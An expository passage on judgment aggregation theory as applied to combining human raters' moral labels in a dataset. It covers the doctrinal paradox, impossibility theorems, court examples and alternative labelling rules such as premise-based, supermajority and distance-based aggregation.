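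In one of Liu and Xia's examples, every rater has either a 64% or a 70% chance of accepting both premises, and the risk of contradiction shrinks exponentially as raters are added. In another, some raters are equally likely to give any consistent answer, while the rest have a 32% chance of giving each of the three judgment sets that together produce the contradiction. The risk then persists however many raters there are. Liu and Xia confirmed both patterns with a million simulated trials for each assignment of probabilities. Differences between raters therefore don't in themselves make the contradiction disappear.

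*Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven, 2012) reports a much lower chance of inconsistency, but its figure doesn't carry over to moral labels. The paper simulates people who revise their whole outlook by averaging it with the outlooks of others who think similarly. The chance that someone ends up with an inconsistent outlook is always below 2%, and it falls as the number of issues or people grows. But each outlook is a list of the situations the person considers possible, and it becomes inconsistent only if averaging rules out every situation. Raters who must answer yes or no to each proposition cannot leave several possibilities open in this way, and a majority vote combines the answers of all raters, including those who think differently.

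Comparisons such as "the lie is worse than the theft" also seem less likely to produce a contradiction. If three raters each choose one of the six possible rankings of three acts at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle, or 5.6%. List shows that if raters are even slightly more likely to put one particular option first than any other, the chance of a cycle approaches zero as the group grows, at least when their full rankings follow from those first-choice chances in a standard way. But in the promise case, a similarly slight lean towards accepting each premise can make a contradiction almost certain as the group grows.

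### Raters who line up

Some patterns of opinion guarantee consistent majorities. List calls one of them unidimensional alignment. A profile has this property if the raters can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. Here are five raters, ordered from strictest to most lenient about promises:

| | A: binding | B: no excuse | C: wrong |
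|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 3 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 4 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 5 | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | no | no |

The majority row is the same as rater 3's because rater 3 is in the middle of the line. A majority here means at least three people, and three people counted from either end include the one in the middle. So a proposition wins if and only if the middle rater accepts it, and the majority set is consistent because the middle rater is. The original three raters cannot line up in this way. Rater 1 would have to stand between the other two to keep the supporters of A on one side and those of B on the other, but rater 1 is also the only supporter of C and would then have an opponent on each side.

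A weaker condition, which List calls value restriction, is also enough to make the majority labels consistent. It requires every minimally inconsistent set to contain two propositions that no rater accepts together. In the promise case, at least one of the three judgment sets needed for the contradiction is then missing. For example, if everyone who thinks the promise was binding also thinks nothing excused breaking it, nobody accepts only A, and the majority labels will be consistent.

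List suggests that opinions may line up in societies with a strong left-right divide, or after people have discussed an issue together, but treats this as an empirical question for each group. Moral verdicts could line up if raters differed mainly in how strict they were, but not if they reached the same verdict for different reasons, as raters 2 and 3 do in the original example. Raters who label cases alone also have no chance to discuss them and reach a shared view of what is at issue.

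Near-perfect alignment doesn't rule out the contradiction when opinion is evenly split. Suppose 49% accept both premises, 47% reject both, 2% accept only A and 2% accept only B. Then 51% accept A, 51% accept B and 49% accept C. Alignment would be perfect without either one of the two small groups, but with both present, the population's majority verdicts contradict each other. The margins are so narrow that only a very large panel would reliably show this.

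### Evidence from courts and referendums

The US Supreme Court produced almost exactly this pattern in *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas Co.* (1989). It had to decide whether Congress had the power to expose states to a certain kind of lawsuit and whether a particular statute had used that power. The suit could proceed only if both answers were yes. *The Doctrinal Paradox & International Law* (Chilton and Tingley, 2012) reports that four justices answered yes to both questions, three answered no to both, Justice White answered yes only to the first, and Justice Scalia answered yes only to the second. Each question therefore received five yes votes out of nine, but only four justices had reasons for letting the suit proceed. White then voted to allow it, contrary to his own reasoning, so that the result would match the majority answers. Two years later, in *Arizona v. Fulminante*, a case about a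 coerced confession, Justice Kennedy changed his vote on the outcome for the same reason.

Chilton and Tingley quote a 1996 estimate by legal scholar John Rogers that the choice between voting on issues and voting on outcomes might have changed the result in well over a hundred cases, and certainly would have in 20 or 30 Supreme Court cases. Cohen, in *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox*, reports that scholars had found roughly twenty cases of the paradox in the Supreme Court's history, and identifies eleven of a special kind. To find the eleven, Cohen searched a legal database for Supreme Court cases without a majority opinion, then read those that discussed overruling an earlier decision and counted the votes on each issue. The two lists overlap. For example, *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* is one of Cohen's eleven and was already a standard example of the paradox.

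Cohen's cases seem to raise only one question, but some justices also ask whether the precedent governing that question should stand. In *Hein v. Freedom from Religion Foundation* (2007), taxpayers wanted to sue under the precedent *Flast*. Seven of the nine justices were unwilling to overrule *Flast*, and six thought it covered the case. Yet the taxpayers lost by five votes to four, because two justices would have overruled *Flast* and three others thought it didn't apply. Moral raters can divide in the same way when some reject a principle and others think it doesn't apply to the case.

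None of these counts gives a rate, because they don't include the number of cases in which a conflict could have occurred. A rate for the Supreme Court also wouldn't transfer easily to moral labels, because judges know how their colleagues intend to vote and sometimes change their own votes in response, as White and Kennedy did. Raters who answer separately can't do this, so any contradiction among them remains in the data.

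Evidence from large electorates is thinner still. List cites a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker (1997) of a 1990 California referendum on three related environmental proposals. Voters passed two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of those sampled had chosen that combination. Any combination of results was permissible, so this was not a contradiction, but it shows how few people may support a package that majorities have assembled piece by piece. If voters had also voted on the package, it would presumably have lost.

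### The missing rate for moral labels

None of these studies measured how often majority moral labels contradict one another. Liu and Xia attribute the limited empirical work on the paradox to a lack of datasets, because many of its traditional applications, such as court decisions, are infrequent, high-stakes and private. Moral labelling is cheap and repeatable by comparison, so a developer can measure the rate by having the same raters answer every connected question about a random sample of cases.

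The sample must be fairly large. If 100 cases produce no contradictions, a true rate of up to about 3% is still compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level. The rate also applies only to panels of the size tested. A developer who finds few contradictions with three raters cannot assume that fifty would produce equally few. A developer can better predict what a larger panel would do by asking many raters about fewer cases and estimating the share of raters who hold each judgment set. For the promise case, the three inequalities then indicate whether the risk of contradiction will rise or fall as raters are added.

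## Why no question-by-question voting rule removes the problem

When majority labels contradict each other, requiring two-thirds support or giving more weight to the better raters does not solve the problem in general. Majority voting is one example of a proposition-wise rule, which sets each label using only the verdicts on that proposition. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that every rule in one class of proposition-wise rules fails for some group of consistent raters.

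### Four conditions on a labelling pipeline

The theorem concerns aggregation rules, meaning any fixed procedures for turning a profile into labels. List states it with four conditions, each of which corresponds to an ordinary choice in a labelling pipeline.

| Condition | What it requires | Choice in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every profile of complete and consistent judgment sets | The developer admits any consistent answers |
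| Collective rationality | The resulting labels are complete and consistent | Every proposition gets a label, and the labels never contradict one another |
| Systematicity | If the same raters accept p in one profile as accept q in another, the rule accepts p in the first exactly when it accepts q in the second | Every item gets its label from its own votes, by the same standard |
| Anonymity | Swapping judgment sets between raters leaves the labels unchanged | Raters count equally |

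Systematicity combines independence and neutrality. Independence means that the label on a proposition depends only on the verdicts on that proposition. Neutrality means that the same standard applies to all propositions. Because the agenda includes negations, "yes" and "no" must also meet the same standard. Suppose a pipeline labels an act wrong if at least two thirds of raters say so, and not wrong otherwise. "Not wrong" then needs only slightly more than a third of the votes, so the pipeline satisfies independence but not neutrality.

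With an odd number of raters, majority voting meets every condition except consistency. List and Pettit regard universal domain as hard to dispute, because a satisfactory procedure shouldn't depend on which opinions people hold. They also point out that assuming consistent raters makes their theorem stronger. A rule that fails when all raters are consistent will still fail if the developer also admits inconsistent ones.

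### The proof

If the agenda contains A, B and "A and B", along with their negations, no aggregation rule meets all four conditions. The promise case has this form, with C ("breaking it was wrong") in place of "A and B".

For any odd number of raters n, at least three, consider this profile:

| Number of raters | A | B | A and B | Not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (n − 1)/2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
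| 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| (n − 3)/2 | no | no | no | yes |
| Votes for "yes" | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 | (n − 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 |

With three raters, the last group is empty and the profile is the promise case. Anonymity and systematicity imply that the rule must treat two propositions the same way if they have equally many supporters. A, B and "not both" each have (n + 1)/2 supporters, so the rule must accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, the labels are inconsistent. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept not-A, not-B and "A and B", which are also inconsistent.

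Suppose the number of raters is even, and half accept both A and B while the other half accept neither. Then A and not-A have equal support, so the rule must either accept both, which is a contradiction, or accept neither, which leaves A without a label. Breaking ties in favour of "no" would violate neutrality. The proof for an odd number of raters involves no ties, so they are not the underlying problem.

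The argument doesn't depend on the rule following the majority. When A, B and "not both" each get five of nine votes, a rule that requires six votes accepts none of them and none of their negations, which get four votes each. On the same votes, a rule that always follows the minority accepts not-A, not-B and "A and B", which are inconsistent. The theorem also holds if the agenda contains "A or B" or "if A then B" in place of "A and B".

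What the proof supplies is one bad profile for each number of raters. It doesn't show that such profiles are common.

### Giving some raters more weight

If a developer gives up anonymity and trusts some raters more than others, the only rules left for the same kind of agenda are dictatorships, which always copy one particular rater's judgment set, whatever the others answer. Mongin reports that Pauly and van Hees showed this in 2006.

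Weighted voting therefore doesn't help unless one rater outweighs all the others combined. In the promise case, suppose rater 1 has a weight of 3 and the other two have weights of 2. A and B each get 5 of the 7 points, while C gets 3, so the labels are still "binding", "no excuse" and "not wrong".

We can see why by looking at winning coalitions, which List uses to prove a more general theorem. A group of raters is a winning coalition for a proposition if the rule accepts the proposition whenever exactly the members of that group accept it. Under systematicity, the same groups are winning coalitions for every proposition. The proof for the promise case takes five steps.

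1. If a group wins, the remaining raters do not, and if it doesn't win, they do. To see this, let the group accept A and everyone else accept not-A. The rule must accept exactly one of the two.
2. The empty group doesn't win. If it did, the group of all raters would not. Now let every rater accept A but reject B and C. The rule would reject A and accept C, which violates the linking rule.
3. If groups G and H both win, their overlap wins too. Let the raters in both groups accept A, B and C, those only in G accept just A, those only in H accept just B, and everyone else accept nothing. The rule accepts A and B, so it must also accept C, which only the overlap supports.
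4. Taking overlaps repeatedly leads to a smallest winning group, which is part of every other winning group. It isn't empty, by step 2. Suppose it had two or more members, and pick one of them. By step 1, either this rater wins alone or all the other raters win together. But neither of those groups contains the whole smallest group, so it must have only one member.
5. Any group containing that rater wins, because the raters outside it cannot. The labels therefore always match that rater's verdicts.

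Majority voting among three people breaks down at step 3, because any two raters can win together but one rater cannot win alone.

A developer could use a different dictator for each case, labelling it with that one person's answers, if the cases have no logical connection and need not be judged by the same standard. The labels for each case will be as consistent as that person's answers, but the developer loses the benefit of asking several people.

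### Setting different thresholds for different questions

A rule could also keep anonymity and independence but give up neutrality, so that "wrong" could need more votes than "binding". A rule is monotonic if an extra vote for an accepted proposition never causes the rule to reject it. Dietrich and List showed that a rule is anonymous, independent and monotonic exactly when it gives each proposition its own threshold of votes (Endriss 2012, *Judgment Aggregation*).

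We can then work out which thresholds are safe in the promise case. Suppose A, B and C need a, b and c votes out of n, where each threshold is between 1 and n, and the label is "no" if there are too few votes.

- Suppose exactly c raters accept all three propositions and the rest accept none. The rule accepts C, so it must accept A and B, which have only c votes each. Therefore a ≤ c and b ≤ c.
- Suppose exactly a raters accept A and exactly b accept B, with as little overlap as possible. The rule accepts A and B, so it must accept C. The smallest possible overlap is a + b − n, or zero if that is negative. Therefore c ≤ a + b − n.

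Combining a ≤ c with c ≤ a + b − n gives b ≥ n. Likewise, a ≥ n, so c ≥ n too. The only safe thresholds require unanimity for all three propositions.

For the contract case, Mongin gives the example of a rule that accepts a positive proposition if everyone accepts it and otherwise accepts its negation. The rule's labels are always consistent, because everyone accepts C exactly when everyone accepts both A and B. The promise case therefore has a question-by-question rule that treats raters equally and never produces a contradiction.

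The drawback of requiring unanimity is that a single dissenter can prevent the label "wrong". If each of eleven raters independently has a 95% chance of judging an act wrong, the label will be "not wrong" 43% of the time. With 101 raters, it will be "not wrong" more than 99% of the time. A larger panel makes the labels less representative of the raters because it is more likely to include a dissenter.

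Even this option fails on a slightly larger agenda. Suppose raters judge whether a man harmed a customer and whether he deceived her. They agree that he owes an apology if he did either, and compensation if he did both. The "both" rule makes unanimity the only safe threshold for harm and deception. By a symmetric argument, the "either" rule requires a threshold of one vote, so no threshold can satisfy both rules if there is more than one rater.

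### When only dictatorships remain

These agendas differ in how their propositions imply one another. One proposition conditionally entails a second if, together with additional propositions from the agenda, it implies the second. The additional propositions must be compatible with the first proposition and, separately, with the denial of the second. In the promise case, "binding" conditionally entails "wrong", with "no excuse" as the additional proposition.

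An agenda is path-connected if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition to every other. The promise case isn't path-connected. Denying that the promise was binding implies that breaking it was not wrong, but no chain leads from a denial back to an acceptance. This one-way structure allows a rule to favour "no". The customer case is path-connected. There, denying harm leads to an acceptance, because if the man owes an apology and didn't harm her, he must have deceived her.

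Path-connectedness makes neutrality unavoidable. Suppose a group can get p accepted even when everyone else rejects it, and p implies q when combined with some other propositions. Suppose also that everyone accepts those other propositions, but only the group accepts p and q. A rule that respects unanimity accepts the other propositions. It also accepts p, because the group does, so it must accept q. The group can therefore get q accepted over everyone else's rejection too. If chains of such implications connect all the propositions, the same groups can do this for every one of them. A developer who required only independence and respect for unanimity therefore gets systematicity as well, which the argument from overlapping coalitions needs.

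By the same reasoning, putting the linking rule to a vote can make matters worse. Mongin shows that the contract agenda becomes path-connected when the judges also vote on "liable if and only if there was a contract and a breach". This result depends on reading the rule as a claim about one case. A judge who rejects that claim and denies that there was a contract must hold the defendant liable. If raters vote instead on a general moral principle, rejecting it may imply nothing about the case, and the unanimity rule can survive.

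### Agendas built from "if and only if"

Some agendas fall outside a dictatorship theorem for a different reason. Suppose raters judge whether X acted wrongly, whether Y acted wrongly, and whether the two deserve the same verdict. The third proposition is true if and only if the answers to the first two match. Majority voting can produce a contradiction here, as in the example of the shop and the bank. But if the number of raters is odd, a rule that accepts a proposition when an odd number of them accept it never produces a contradiction.

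If 1 stands for "yes" and 0 for "no", every consistent row of answers to these three questions contains an odd number of 1s. Adding up an odd number of such rows gives an odd total, so an odd number of the three columns must have odd sums. The rule answers "yes" for those columns and "no" for the rest, which again gives a consistent row. The rule satisfies all four of List and Pettit's conditions. It can do so because their theorem applies only to agendas containing a connection such as "and".

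However, the rule gives perverse results. In the earlier example, six of seven raters thought the cases deserved the same verdict, four condemned X and three condemned Y. Six and four are even and three is odd, so the labels are "different verdicts", "X did not act wrongly" and "Y acted wrongly". All three contradict the majority, and no rater holds that combination of views. The rule also violates monotonicity, since a fifth vote to condemn X would change the label to "X acted wrongly" but a sixth would change it back.

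In *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (2005), Dietrich and List describe a rule of this kind and credit the idea to Dokow and Holzman. The rule works on agendas that are not even-number-negatable. An agenda is even-number-negatable if negating an even number of members can make one of its minimally inconsistent sets consistent. The promise case has this property, because negating A and B in {A, B, not-C} gives the consistent set {not-A, not-B, not-C}. Agendas whose only logical connections are "not" and "if and only if" lack it, because negating an even number of members of any of their minimally inconsistent sets leaves the set inconsistent.

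List brings the main results together. All of them assume universal domain and collective rationality.

| Further requirements on the rule | Agendas affected | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Those with a minimally inconsistent set of three or more, and even-number-negatable | Dictatorships and inverse dictatorships |
| Systematicity and monotonicity | Those with a minimally inconsistent set of three or more | Dictatorships |
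| Independence and respect for unanimity | Path-connected and even-number-negatable | Dictatorships |
| Independence, respect for unanimity and monotonicity | Path-connected | Dictatorships |

An inverse dictatorship always gives the opposite of one rater's answers. It can be consistent only on agendas where reversing every answer in a consistent set produces another consistent set, which isn't true of the promise case. Dietrich and List proved the first result, Nehring and Puppe proved the two that assume monotonicity, and Dokow and Holzman proved the one that assumes independence and unanimity without monotonicity.

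With at least three raters, the converse also holds, so if an agenda lacks the stated property, some other rule meets the requirements. But Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, notes that the theorems don't specify that rule. It may be as unattractive as the odd-number rule, or it may give every rater a veto.

### Comparisons and Arrow's theorem

The most famous impossibility theorem in social choice theory, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, concerns rules that turn any combination of individual rankings of at least three options into a collective ranking. Arrow required such a rule to rank one option above another whenever everyone prefers it, and to order any two options based only on how individuals order those two. He proved that only a dictatorship can meet these requirements.

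Dietrich and List derive a version of this theorem from the result for path-connected agendas. As with Condorcet's cycle, they write each ranking as yes-or-no answers about pairs of options, and transitivity is one of the linking rules. Arrow's condition on pairs then becomes independence, and his condition on unanimous preferences becomes respect for unanimity. The remaining step is to check that the agenda has the two properties that the result for path-connected agendas requires.

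Three acts are enough to show that such an agenda is path-connected. "The lie is worse than the theft" implies "the lie is worse than the broken promise", given that the theft is worse than the broken promise. "The lie is worse than the broken promise" implies "the theft is worse than the broken promise", given that the theft is worse than the lie. "The theft is worse than the broken promise" implies "the theft is worse than the lie", given that the broken promise is worse than the lie. The chain ends with the reverse of its first comparison, so any group that can get one accepted can get the other accepted. The agenda is also even-number-negatable, since reversing two comparisons in a cycle produces an ordinary ranking.

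This derivation covers rankings without ties. With ties, Dietrich and List's method gives a slightly weaker result than Arrow's, and Mongin calls the known ways of recovering the full theorem roundabout. The version without ties already applies to labelling in which evaluators compare chatbot answers in pairs and must choose one each time. No voting rule that settles each pair separately can then guarantee a ranking, unless it follows one evaluator or ignores some unanimous preferences.

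### Leaving contested questions unlabelled

A developer could also give up completeness and leave some propositions unlabeled, but how much this helps depends on what the developer still requires of the labels. One modest requirement is deductive closure, which means that the rule must accept every proposition in the agenda that its labels imply. List reports that replacing completeness with deductive closure leaves only oligarchies on the agendas that previously allowed only dictatorships. An oligarchy accepts a proposition exactly when every member of some fixed group accepts it.

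If raters must count equally, the fixed group has to include everyone, so only unanimous verdicts become labels. In the promise case, the raters disagree about all three propositions, so the rule would produce no labels. If developers require only that the labels be consistent, a sufficiently high threshold of votes also works.

### Whether independence is worth keeping

Systematicity has few defenders. List and Pettit concede that it is demanding, and suggest a weaker version that applies the same standard only to propositions with the same logical form. Mongin thinks its only advantages are technical. It takes no account of what propositions mean, and it makes premises and conclusions interchangeable even though premises are reasons for conclusions and not the reverse. But rejecting neutrality offers limited relief, because on a path-connected agenda independence and respect for unanimity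 together imply neutrality.

Independence has more in its favour. Anyone can check a label by counting the votes in a single column, and a developer can add questions later without changing existing labels. Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation*, builds on this second point to argue that independence prevents a form of manipulation, because whoever writes the agenda cannot reverse the label on a question by adding or removing other questions.

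The protection is incomplete, because the developer can still replace a question with an equivalent one. Suppose rater 1 condemns both X and Y, rater 2 condemns only X, and rater 3 condemns neither. If the developer asks about X and Y, the majority condemns X and clears Y. If the developer asks about X and whether X and Y deserve the same verdict, majorities answer "wrong" and "same verdict", which together imply that Y is wrong. The verdict on Y changes even though each rater's answers to one pair of questions determine their answers to the other.

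Dietrich shows that preventing such reversals would require a much stronger form of independence, which applies to every proposition whose truth the agenda settles. If the agenda has at least two propositions that are not trivially related, the only rules that satisfy this condition along with universal domain and collective rationality are dictatorships and rules that give the same labels whatever the raters answer. This holds even for two unconnected questions. Ordinary independence therefore prevents some ways of manipulating an agenda, but no rule worth using prevents them all.

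Independence also discourages raters from answering dishonestly. If a developer derives the verdict in the promise case from majority votes on the premises, rater 3 can change it from "wrong" to "not wrong" by falsely answering that there was an excuse. According to List, an aggregation rule prevents such manipulation if and only if it is independent and monotonic. Paid annotators who don't know how the developer will combine their answers have little reason to lie, but campaigners invited to represent a point of view might have a strong one.

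The main argument against independence is that it discards relevant information. Raters' answers about the promise and the excuse bear directly on whether breaking the promise was wrong, but an independent rule cannot use them to settle that question. Dietrich suggests requiring independence only for the premises, so that the conclusion's label can depend on theirs.

Mongin shows that this restriction has its own problem. Suppose an act is wrong if it harms someone, deceives someone or breaks a promise, and each of three raters thinks a different one of these grounds applies. The raters reject each ground by two votes to one, so a rule that derives the verdict from the grounds labels the act "not wrong", although all three raters condemned it. Mongin proved that on some richly connected agendas, only dictatorships can decide each premise from its own votes and also respect unanimous verdicts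 on both premises and conclusions.

He blames the unanimity requirement. The raters agree on the verdict for incompatible reasons, and he calls such agreement spurious. This is persuasive if the labels are meant to record shared reasons, but less so for a developer who mainly wants verdicts and would have to explain why the dataset labels an act excusable when every rater condemned it.

These theorems concern the form of voting rules and assume nothing about whether the raters are right, so they don't imply that moral questions lack correct answers or that a group cannot hold a coherent moral view. Dietrich and List consider the theorems useful for identifying which conditions a developer must relax to get consistent labels. List considers independence the most promising condition to relax, because a rule without it can still label every proposition, accept any consistent answers and treat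 raters equally.

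## Aggregation rules that give consistent labels

A developer can get consistent labels from any panel of consistent raters by letting the votes on one question affect the label on another, or by leaving some questions unlabelled. Several rules do this, and they can produce opposite verdicts from the same answers. Two panels judging the promise case, where C holds if and only if A and B both do, illustrate the differences.

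| Judgment set | A: binding | B: no excuse | C: wrong | Panel of seven | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all three | yes | yes | yes | 3 raters | 1 rater |
| Accept only A | yes | no | no | 2 raters | 2 raters |
| Accept only B | no | yes | no | 2 raters | 2 raters |

In the panel of seven, A and B get five votes each and C gets three. In the panel of five, A and B get three votes each and C gets one. Majority voting therefore gives the same contradictory labels in both panels, "binding", "no excuse" and "not wrong", although C loses by only one vote in the panel of seven and by three in the panel of five.

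### Voting on the premises

The premise-based rule takes a majority vote on A and another on B, then derives C from the linking rule. Both panels accept both premises, so the rule labels the act "wrong" in both cases, although only one of the five raters in the smaller panel thinks the act was wrong.

Votes on C have no effect, so the rule satisfies independence only for the premises. Dietrich, who suggested restricting independence in this way, proves that the restriction works if the premises are logically independent, meaning that any combination of answers to them is consistent. The developer can then settle the premises by some other method, such as a weighted vote, and still get consistent labels. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* adds that the labels are complete only if every combination of answers to the premises settles every conclusion.

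The rule's typical failure is overriding the raters' own verdicts, as in the panel of five. It can override even a unanimous verdict, as in the earlier example of three raters who condemn an act on three different grounds.

It can also be unclear which propositions are the premises. In the example of the shop and the bank, majorities condemned X, cleared Y and thought the two deserved the same verdict. The answers to any two of these questions settle the third, so a developer could choose any two as premises:

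| Premises | Labels from the vote | Derived label |
|---|---|---|
| X wrong; Y wrong | X wrong, Y not wrong | different verdicts |
| Same verdict; X wrong | same verdict, X wrong | Y wrong |
| Same verdict; Y wrong | same verdict, Y not wrong | X not wrong |

Dietrich and List recommend the premise-based approach where some variables clearly depend on others, but warn that in a complex system such as the climate, it may be unclear which variables depend on which. Moral reasoning can have the same problem, because people use principles to judge cases but also reject a principle when it gives the wrong verdict on a case.

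For rating scales, Dietrich and List take the median score on each premise and calculate the other scores from those medians. In the earlier example, where blame equals the lower of the scores for harm and intent, both medians are 4. The rule therefore sets blame at 4, even though two of the three raters put it at 0.

### Voting on the conclusion

The conclusion-based rule takes a majority vote on C and leaves A and B unlabelled. Both panels get the label "not wrong".

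This rule gives up completeness, so the dataset contains verdicts without reasons. The developer cannot fill in the reasons later by majority vote, because A and B would both win and bring back the contradiction. In the panel of five, two of the four raters who clear the act think there was an excuse, and the other two think the promise was never binding. These views have different implications for other cases, but the label "not wrong" doesn't distinguish between them.

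Ignoring the premises guarantees consistent labels only if majority voting on the conclusions alone cannot produce a contradiction. For example, when a developer asks which of three acts is worse, two at a time, there are no premises to ignore, but majority voting can still produce a cycle.

### Settling questions in a fixed order

Under a sequential priority rule, the developer puts the propositions in order and takes them one at a time. If the majority answer is compatible with the labels already given, it becomes the next label. Otherwise, the label follows from the earlier ones. There are six possible orders in the promise case, and they lead to three different results in each panel:

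| Order | Labels |
|---|---|
| A, B, C or B, A, C | binding, no excuse, wrong |
| A, C, B or C, A, B | binding, excused, not wrong |
| B, C, A or C, B, A | not binding, no excuse, not wrong |

This rule overrides the majority's answer to whichever question comes last. If the conclusion comes last, the result is the same as under the premise-based rule, which List describes as a special case of this one. If the conclusion comes first, the verdict follows the majority, but the order of the premises determines the reason for it.

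The rule gives up independence, because earlier labels can override the votes on later questions. List notes that this dependence on order may be an advantage or a drawback. An order can reflect real differences in status, as when constitutional principles take priority over ordinary law. But whoever sets the order can use it to choose the result. A developer can reduce this risk by fixing one order for all similar cases before seeing any votes.

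Alternatively, the votes can determine the order. Slavkovik's catalogue includes a ranked agenda rule, which takes the answers with the most support first. In the panel of seven, A and B have five votes each and not-C has four, so the rule accepts A and B and labels the act "wrong". In the panel of five, not-C comes first with four votes, so the label is "not wrong". A and B then tie with three votes each, and the developer needs another way to decide which to keep.

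### Requiring a large majority

A supermajority rule also prevents contradictions if its threshold is high enough for every label. If the largest minimally inconsistent set has k members, requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the votes for each label is sufficient.

To see why, suppose n raters vote and the rule accepts all k members of such a set. Fewer than n/k raters reject each member, so there are fewer than n rejections in total. At least one rater therefore accepts the whole set, which a consistent rater cannot do. The same argument covers smaller sets.

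In the promise case k is 3, so a label needs more than two thirds of the votes. In the panel of seven, that means five votes. "Binding" and "no excuse" reach that threshold, but there is no verdict because not-C has only four votes. In the panel of five, a label needs four votes. The act gets the label "not wrong", but neither premise gets one. The original panel of three gets no labels, because a label would need all three votes.

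The labels for the panel of seven are consistent but not deductively closed, because A and B together imply C but the dataset leaves C blank. If the developer later infers C from A and B, the verdict is "wrong", the same as under the premise-based rule.

A developer who doesn't know k can use the number of questions in the linked group instead. A minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions never includes both a proposition and its negation, so it cannot have more members than there are questions. This is safe but requires a large majority. With ten linked questions, each label needs more than 90% of the votes, so a panel of ten or fewer must be unanimous.

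The supermajority rule keeps independence and treats all raters and propositions alike, but it gives up completeness. The questions it leaves unlabeled tend to be those that divide the raters, so a dataset built this way will contain mostly easy questions. List also points out that a small minority can block a label.

### Choosing the closest consistent answers

The distance-based rule looks for a compromise between the raters. It has three steps:

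1. List every judgment set that the linking rule permits.
2. For each one, count the disagreements with the raters' verdicts, adding up over all raters and questions.
3. Choose the judgment set with the fewest disagreements.

A rater who accepts only A, for example, disagrees with "accept all three" on B and C, which adds two to the count. The totals for the two panels are:

| Candidate | Panel of seven | Panel of five |
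|---|---|---|
| Accept all three | 8 | 8 |
| Accept only A | 10 | 6 |
| Accept only B | 10 | 6 |
| Accept none | 13 | 7 |

The rule labels the act "wrong" for the panel of seven and "not wrong" for the panel of five. The premise-based rule labels it "wrong" for both.

The size of the majorities explains the difference. Reversing a majority label adds as many disagreements as the number of votes by which it won. In the panel of seven, reversing A or B adds three and reversing C adds only one, so the rule reverses C. In the panel of five, reversing A or B adds one and reversing C adds three, so the rule reverses a premise. In general, the rule restores consistency by reversing the majorities with the smallest combined margin, and it keeps the majority labels if they are already consistent.

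A developer can therefore apply this rule knowing only the linking rule and the number of votes for each proposition. This is useful for published datasets that give vote totals without each person's judgment set. The rule still violates independence, because the label on C depends on the vote totals for A and B.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distance-based rules came from belief merging, a branch of computer science that studies how to combine conflicting databases or expert opinions. This version is also called the "Kemeny rule" (as in *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure*, 2016), after a similar rule for combining rankings.

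Ties are common in small panels. The five raters' answers are equally close to "accept only A" and "accept only B". Both sets include the label "not wrong", but for different reasons. The developer can publish only the labels that the tied sets share, here "not wrong", or choose a tie-breaking method in advance. In the original panel of three, accepting all three propositions, only A, or only B each gives four disagreements. These sets share no label, so the developer needs a tie-breaking method to publish any.

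The count also gives every question equal weight, so repeating a question in different words can change the result. Suppose the developer asks the panel of seven about the verdict in four equivalent ways, such as "breaking the promise was wrong" and "it was wrong not to keep the promise". Reversing the verdict then adds four disagreements, while reversing a premise still adds three. Even if every rater's views stay the same, the label changes from "wrong" to "not wrong".

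Repeating questions can even overturn a unanimous verdict. If the three raters each condemn an act on a different ground, and the developer asks about each ground in four equivalent ways, then denying every ground and labelling the act "not wrong" gives 15 disagreements with their answers. Condemning it on one ground gives 16, so a rule that minimizes disagreements labels the act "not wrong".

Asking about C four times has the same effect as asking once and giving each disagreement about C a weight of four. With a weight of zero, the distance-based rule gives the same labels as the premise-based rule. With a large enough weight, it always follows the majority on C. The verdict is "wrong" for the panel of seven if the weight is below three, and for the panel of five only if the weight is below one third. The developer therefore has to decide how much the raters' verdicts should count relative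 to their reasons, and counting every question equally is one possible choice.

### Adopting one rater's answers

Endriss and Grandi (2014), in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voters*, propose using the whole judgment set of the rater who best represents the group as the labels. These labels are consistent because that rater's judgments are, and they never include an answer that every rater rejects.

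The rule gives up independence, but it isn't a dictatorship, because the choice of rater depends on everyone's answers. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) points out that dictatorships are a special case of representative-voter rules.

One way to pick the rater is to minimise total disagreement with the panel. For the panel of seven, this selects one of the three raters who accept everything, whose total disagreement is 8. For the panel of five, the raters who accept only A tie with those who accept only B. Both results match those of the distance-based rule, because in both panels at least one rater holds each winning judgment set.

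*Graph Aggregation* mentions another version, which picks the rater closest to the majority outcome. In both panels all the raters tie under this version, because the majority set {A, B, not-C} differs by one answer from each of the three judgment sets that raters hold. This version ignores the size of each majority, which the distance-based rule uses to select an outcome.

Limiting the choice to sets of verdicts that raters hold can increase the number of disagreements, but the increase is limited. *Representative Committees of Peers* (2020) cites a result that picking one of n voters at random gives, on average, at most 2 − 2/n times the smallest possible number of disagreements. The most representative rater does at least as well as the average rater, so the same limit applies to choosing that rater's set.

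To prove this, let D be the smallest possible total, and let dᵢ be the number of questions on which rater i disagrees with the best judgment set, so that the dᵢ add up to D. Raters i and j disagree with each other on at most dᵢ + dⱼ questions. Adding up these limits for each rater paired with every other rater gives at most 2(n − 1)D. Dividing by n gives an average total of at most (2 − 2/n)D. For the panel of seven, the limit is about 1.7 times the best total of 8, or about 13.7. A randomly chosen rater's average total is about 9.1, well below that limit.

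The rule typically fails when a developer applies it to too many questions at once. Suppose ten raters answer ten unrelated questions, and each rater is the only dissenter on a different one. The majority labels conflict with 10 of the raters' answers. Adopting any one rater's answers as the labels raises that to 18 and includes one label that nine of the ten raters reject. To avoid this, a developer can select a representative separately for each group of linked questions.

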